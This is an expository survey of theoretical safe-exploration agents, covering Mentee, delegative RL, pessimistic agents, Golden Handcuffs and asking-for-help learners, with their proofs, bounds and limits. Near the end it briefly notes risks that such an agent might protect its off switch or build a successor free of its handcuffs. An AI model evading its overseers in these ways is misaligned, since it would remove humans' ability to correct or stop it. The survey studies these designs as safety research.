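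The experiments on AIQI contain no traps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* compares a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI in rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker, and a 4 × 4 grid. Each test used eight random seeds. AIQI did better for the same computing time in all three, since it does no planning. Its exploration rate started at 99.9% and took about 46,000 of the 100,000 steps to fall to its minimum of 1%.

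The comparison is a poor guide to how well the two agents learn from the same experience. In rock-paper-scissors, AIXI's approximation was still set to choose at random about 95% of the time when its learning period ended at step 5,000. According to the paper, the approximation can also reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

### Which kind of optimality should designers want?

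Cohen and colleagues defend AIXI's caution, so a reader asked why their paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that a Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety, but not necessarily the right one. How much it explores depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that requiring only Bayes-optimality rules out very little, so the requirement is useful only if the designer can also say what makes a prior good. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot be safe in a world where destruction remains possible.

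Another reader objected that real agents know more than the theorem assumes. People don't have to keep checking whether the laws of physics have changed overnight, the reader argued, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen agreed that the best policy for the actual world exists and that one could follow it, but said that people are often uncertain about less far-fetched things, and must then either give up some knowledge or risk disaster.

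A third response was that some exploration is safe in an ordinary sense. Someone who tries an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether they will like it, but is confident that it won't kill them. A patient Bayes-optimal agent already makes this distinction, because the risk of a harmless failure deters it far less than the risk of a trap. But the agent must already have good reason to believe that an action is safe, and it can't safely get that reason by exploring.

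One participant looked for a weaker standard that would still guarantee good behaviour, but kept returning to expected utility. Requiring an agent to do well on average over the environments it might plausibly face means choosing how much each environment counts, and those weights are a prior. The only alternative Cohen could suggest was to require the agent to do at least as well as a mentor. Cohen and colleagues know of no stronger guarantee for all computable environments that doesn't lead to the agent's destruction or incapacitation.

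## Can an agent learn without taking the risks itself?

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that meets the mentor standard. It explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. The mentor could be a pilot for a flying task, a surgeon for an operation, or an existing program with a good safety record. The mentor doesn't have to earn much reward, but the designers must trust it not to cause the disaster they fear.

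### Mentee

Mentee usually follows the Bayes-optimal policy. At each step, it also works out how much it would expect to learn, about both the environment and the mentor's policy, if the mentor acted for the next $m$ steps. If $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m$ is this expected information gain, the probability of handing over at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{A_m}{m(m+1)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses, and $A_m$ is the average of $\min(1, \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m/m)$ over step $t$ and the $m-1$ steps before it. The average covers stretches of mentoring that could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago, as in Inq. Each $A_m$ is at most 1 and the fractions $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1, so $p_t$ never exceeds 1.

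Inq looks for the most informative actions, but Mentee considers only what the mentor would probably do. If the mentor never takes the possibly fatal action in the earlier test problem, Mentee never explores by taking it.

When Mentee's horizon is bounded, the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Like Inq, Mentee can learn only a limited amount. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it predicts the value of the mentor's policy accurately. It then chooses the policy with the highest value under its mixture, so it does at least as well as the mentor.

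This makes Mentee's exploration safe, but not its other actions. If Mentee has credence 0.6 that the untried action is good, it takes the action without asking because it expects that action to be better. Watching the mentor avoid the action doesn't warn Mentee, because its credences about the mentor are independent of its credences about the environment. If its credence is 0.4 and the mentor never tries the action, Mentee can miss out on it forever, even if it is good.

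In the 2020 grid experiment, the mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 6.7% of its steps, and earned more reward than the mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves. The mentor led Mentee safely to the dispensers, and Mentee learned to return to them. The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps made the test easier for Mentee, and a mentor that otherwise moves at random is easy to beat.

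Cohen and colleagues compare this arrangement to parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not its neck. They hope that by the time the child grows up, it will know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Learning from what an advisor avoids

In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy introduced in 2019, the agent can infer danger from an advisor's choices. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs an environment with a policy the advisor might follow there. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "$\varepsilon$-sane" under every hypothesis. Such an advisor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

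Delegating a single action solves Kosoy's version of HeavenHell, in which either action $a$ or action $b$ is fatal. A sane advisor never takes the fatal action, so if the agent delegates its first action and sees the advisor take $a$, it concludes that $b$ is fatal.

In general, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and follows the best policy for it for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also discards hypotheses whose credence falls below a threshold. This keeps very unlikely hypotheses from making it delegate forever, but there is a small risk that it discards the true one.

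Kosoy proved that the agent's normalised regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and that the number of delegations is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Regret here is the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy, rather than the advisor's. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on this loss falls to a tenth and the limit on delegations rises tenfold. In a bandit, where every arm is safe, even an advisor that picks arms at random is sane, and the agent can learn which arm is best.

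The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must adjust the algorithm to the discount factor in advance. Both bounds also contain the factor $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this is 1,000, so even ignoring the other factors, the regret bound is not useful until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $10^{12}$.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, return to environments of any kind and add protection against the agent's own mistakes. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by credence and keeps the most probable ones until their total credence exceeds a chosen fraction $\beta$. It then picks the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these environments:

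$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of hypotheses it kept.

In the test problem, a pessimist with $\beta = 0.95$ tries the new action only if its credence in the good hypothesis exceeds 0.95, instead of the usual 0.5. Below 0.95, the trap hypothesis stays in the set, so trying the action has a worst-case value of 0, compared with 0.5 for staying.

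Such an agent would rarely explore by itself, so it too has a mentor. At each step it draws one environment and one mentor policy at random according to its credences, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve there. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is 0, whatever the margin. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent hands over with probability 0.2.

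The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands control to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose the first more than half of the time.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, we can define a double of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever, so the agent can't tell the two apart before $E$. Leike used the same construction to build a dogmatic prior. If the agent keeps the double among its hypotheses, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or hands control to its mentor.

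The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most $(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$, where $w(\mu_E)$ is the double's prior weight. If the mentor never causes $E$ either, $E$ probably never happens. The theorem applies only if some program can recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory, but the designers don't have to know how to describe $E$.

Under this reasoning, a mentor has an easier task than a person who must watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, yet never carry it out themselves because it is so complicated.

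The necessary pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true environment has prior weight $2^{-100}$ and its double needs 20 more bits. To keep the risk below 1%, $1-\beta$ must be below $0.01 \times 2^{-120}$, or about $10^{-38}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment has much more weight when the agent starts acting. They have a practical algorithm for the agent only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

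### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent is pessimistic in a simpler way. It avoids new actions because its prior allows for a reward of $-L$, which never actually occurs. With $L = 99$, an agent that receives 0.5 per step will try a new action only if it assigns a permanent reward of 1 more than 199 times the probability of a permanent reward of $-99$.

The agent has one or more mentors and otherwise follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior. Two triggers make it hand over:

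- If the highest value it can expect falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor acts for one step. The agent then checks the value again.
- At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

The first trigger is for safety. If the agent has credence $p$ that it will get $-L$ forever whatever it does, its value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. It therefore hands over if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.02 when $L$ is 99.

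The second trigger provides exploration. A mentor may know a strategy that yields rewards only after many steps, so the agent must watch long enough to see the result. The schedule makes each mentor's turn long enough that later rewards carry at most $t^{-1/6}$ of the discount weight, or 10% at step 1,000,000. Here is the schedule for $\gamma = 0.99$, with the share of time under a mentor for two discount factors. The shares are calculated from the schedule and exclude safety handovers.

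| Step $t$ | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Time under a mentor, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Time under a mentor, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.1 | 115 steps | 93% | 56% |
| $10^6$ | 0.01 | 230 steps | 70% | 19% |
| $10^9$ | 0.001 | 345 steps | 26% | 3% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0001 | 461 steps | 4% | 0.5% |

The share of actions that a mentor chooses goes to zero, but slowly. After a million steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still more than two thirds.

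### How well the handcuffed agent performs

At each step, let the gap be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, counted as zero if the agent is ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, in expectation,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{gap at step } t)^2 \;=\; O\!\left(T^{2/3}\ln T\right),$$

where "best" covers all mentors with at least some fixed chance of selection. The average squared gap therefore goes to zero. The number of steps at which the gap is at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$.

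Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but at every step it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the history the agent has reached, not one who has acted since the first step. Like asymptotic optimality, the measure therefore doesn't count the lasting damage from past disasters. The constants are also large. With $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.99$, one mentor and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ for the true environment, the full bound allows a gap of 1 at every step until $T$ is about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

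Safety handovers have a limit that doesn't grow with time. Over the agent's whole life, their expected number is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. To expect a value of $-1$ or less, the agent must give negative rewards a discounted probability of at least $1/L$. No negative reward ever arrives, so each such forecast shifts weight towards hypotheses that don't predict them, and the true environment's starting weight limits how often this can happen. In the same example, the limit is 9,900 × 69.3, or about 686,000 handovers.

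### Why the agent never causes a simple event first

Let $E$ be an event that a program can detect from the history, such as the completion of a catastrophic sequence of actions. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects it. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the reference machine, the agent's own policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so.

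The prior again contains a double of every hypothesis that fits the history, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives $-L$ forever. The double's program needs only about $K(E)$ extra bits, and the evidence can't count against it before $E$ happens. So if $E$ occurs for the first time, the agent assigns at least about $2^{-K(E)}$ of its credence to getting $-L$ forever. With $L$ this large, the agent's value falls to $-1$ or below. But the agent acts for itself only when its best available action leads to a value above $-1$, so the action it takes can't trigger $E$.

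If $K(E) + C$ is 20, $L$ must be at least about a million. This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is, because every remaining hypothesis has a double. The pessimistic agent of 2020, by contrast, had to keep the true environment's double in its set, which is why its $\beta$ had to be so close to 1.

Mentors can gradually make an event $E$ acceptable to the agent by causing it themselves. The agent can trigger $E$ for the $n$th time only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L \times 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If that threshold is 1,000, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences.

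Some new events happen whatever the agent does. "Step 1,000,000 has arrived" is a simple event, so with a large enough $L$ the agent will hand over at that step just because the number is round. The handover does little harm, because it lasts only until the agent's value rises above $-1$ again.

A larger $L$ therefore extends safety to more events but loosens the bounds on handovers and performance. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the $L$ needed to cover it. Doubling $L$ doubles the limit on safety handovers and roughly quadruples the main part of the performance bound. With $L$ at about a million, the limit on handovers in the example rises to about 7 billion.

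### Limits of Golden Handcuffs

The agent is uncomputable, since it uses AIXI's prior. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine learning methods can approximate it, because some recent research suggests that neural networks favour simple explanations in a similar way. They have not tested the agent, and think experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of $L$ is both safe and useful.

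The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. If curing a disease is a simple event that no mentor can bring about, a large $L$ prevents the agent from curing it. The agent can outperform its mentors in familiar kinds of situations, but not by being the first to do something that is simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if designers can verify that they are safe.

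Safety depends on the mentors never causing the bad event. That may be harder than it sounds, because each mentor takes over in a situation that the agent and the other mentors created. A mentor that is safe when it acts from the start might not know how to act safely in such a situation.

Finally, the agent plans as if it would never hand over control. Like AIXI, it assumes it will choose all its later actions, although here the assumption is known to be false. Ebtekar and Cohen consider this sturdier than an agent that ignores its off switch, because the agent's own expectation triggers the handover, rather than a button it might learn to protect. But they warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

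### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger guarantee in a more restricted setting. The environment is Markov and the agent sees the full state, but there may be infinitely many states, some steps are irreversible, and the environment never resets. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows what it would do in the current state. The agent learns only from these answers and doesn't use its rewards.

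With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same one twice, so it must apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call their main assumption local generalization. If the agent in state $s$ takes the action the mentor would take in a nearby state $s'$, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's action in $s$ by at most a constant times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be roughly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the states must place the two spots far apart.

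At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent takes the predicted action if the mentor took it when asked for help earlier in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. Otherwise, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random from time to time so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the expected number of requests grow no faster than about

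$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. They count regret from the first step, against a separate run in which the mentor makes all the decisions.

An example with one dimension and a million steps shows how the proof works. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and the agent follows about 32 wrong predictions. Each time, the mentor has already taken the same action in a state at most 0.001 away, so the mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the risk of disaster, for a total of at most about 0.032. A disaster loses at most a million rewards, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000, which is $T^{3/4}$.

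More dimensions make the guarantee much weaker, because the mentor's answers must cover a larger space:

| Dimensions $n$ | Bound for a million steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

A robot with a camera needs far more than 100 dimensions unless its designers find a compact description of what it sees. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and the designer must know a suitably simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. They expect that starting with recorded examples would considerably reduce the number of requests.

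Their guarantee is also only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy with a mediocre but sane advisor. But their agent doesn't need a list of possible environments, while Kosoy's needs a finite list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already done without Bayesian inference, but it guaranteed only that the agent would avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, not that it would earn reward.

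### Abstaining instead of asking

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can decline to act. On each round, the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 and has no lower limit.

If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a cautious agent can achieve sublinear expected regret. It commits only when an input is close enough to familiar ones, and otherwise abstains. As with asking for help, the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut proved that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe place to begin exploring. Even the favourable result assumes the agent knows that doing nothing is safe, which an agent in HeavenHell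 does not know.
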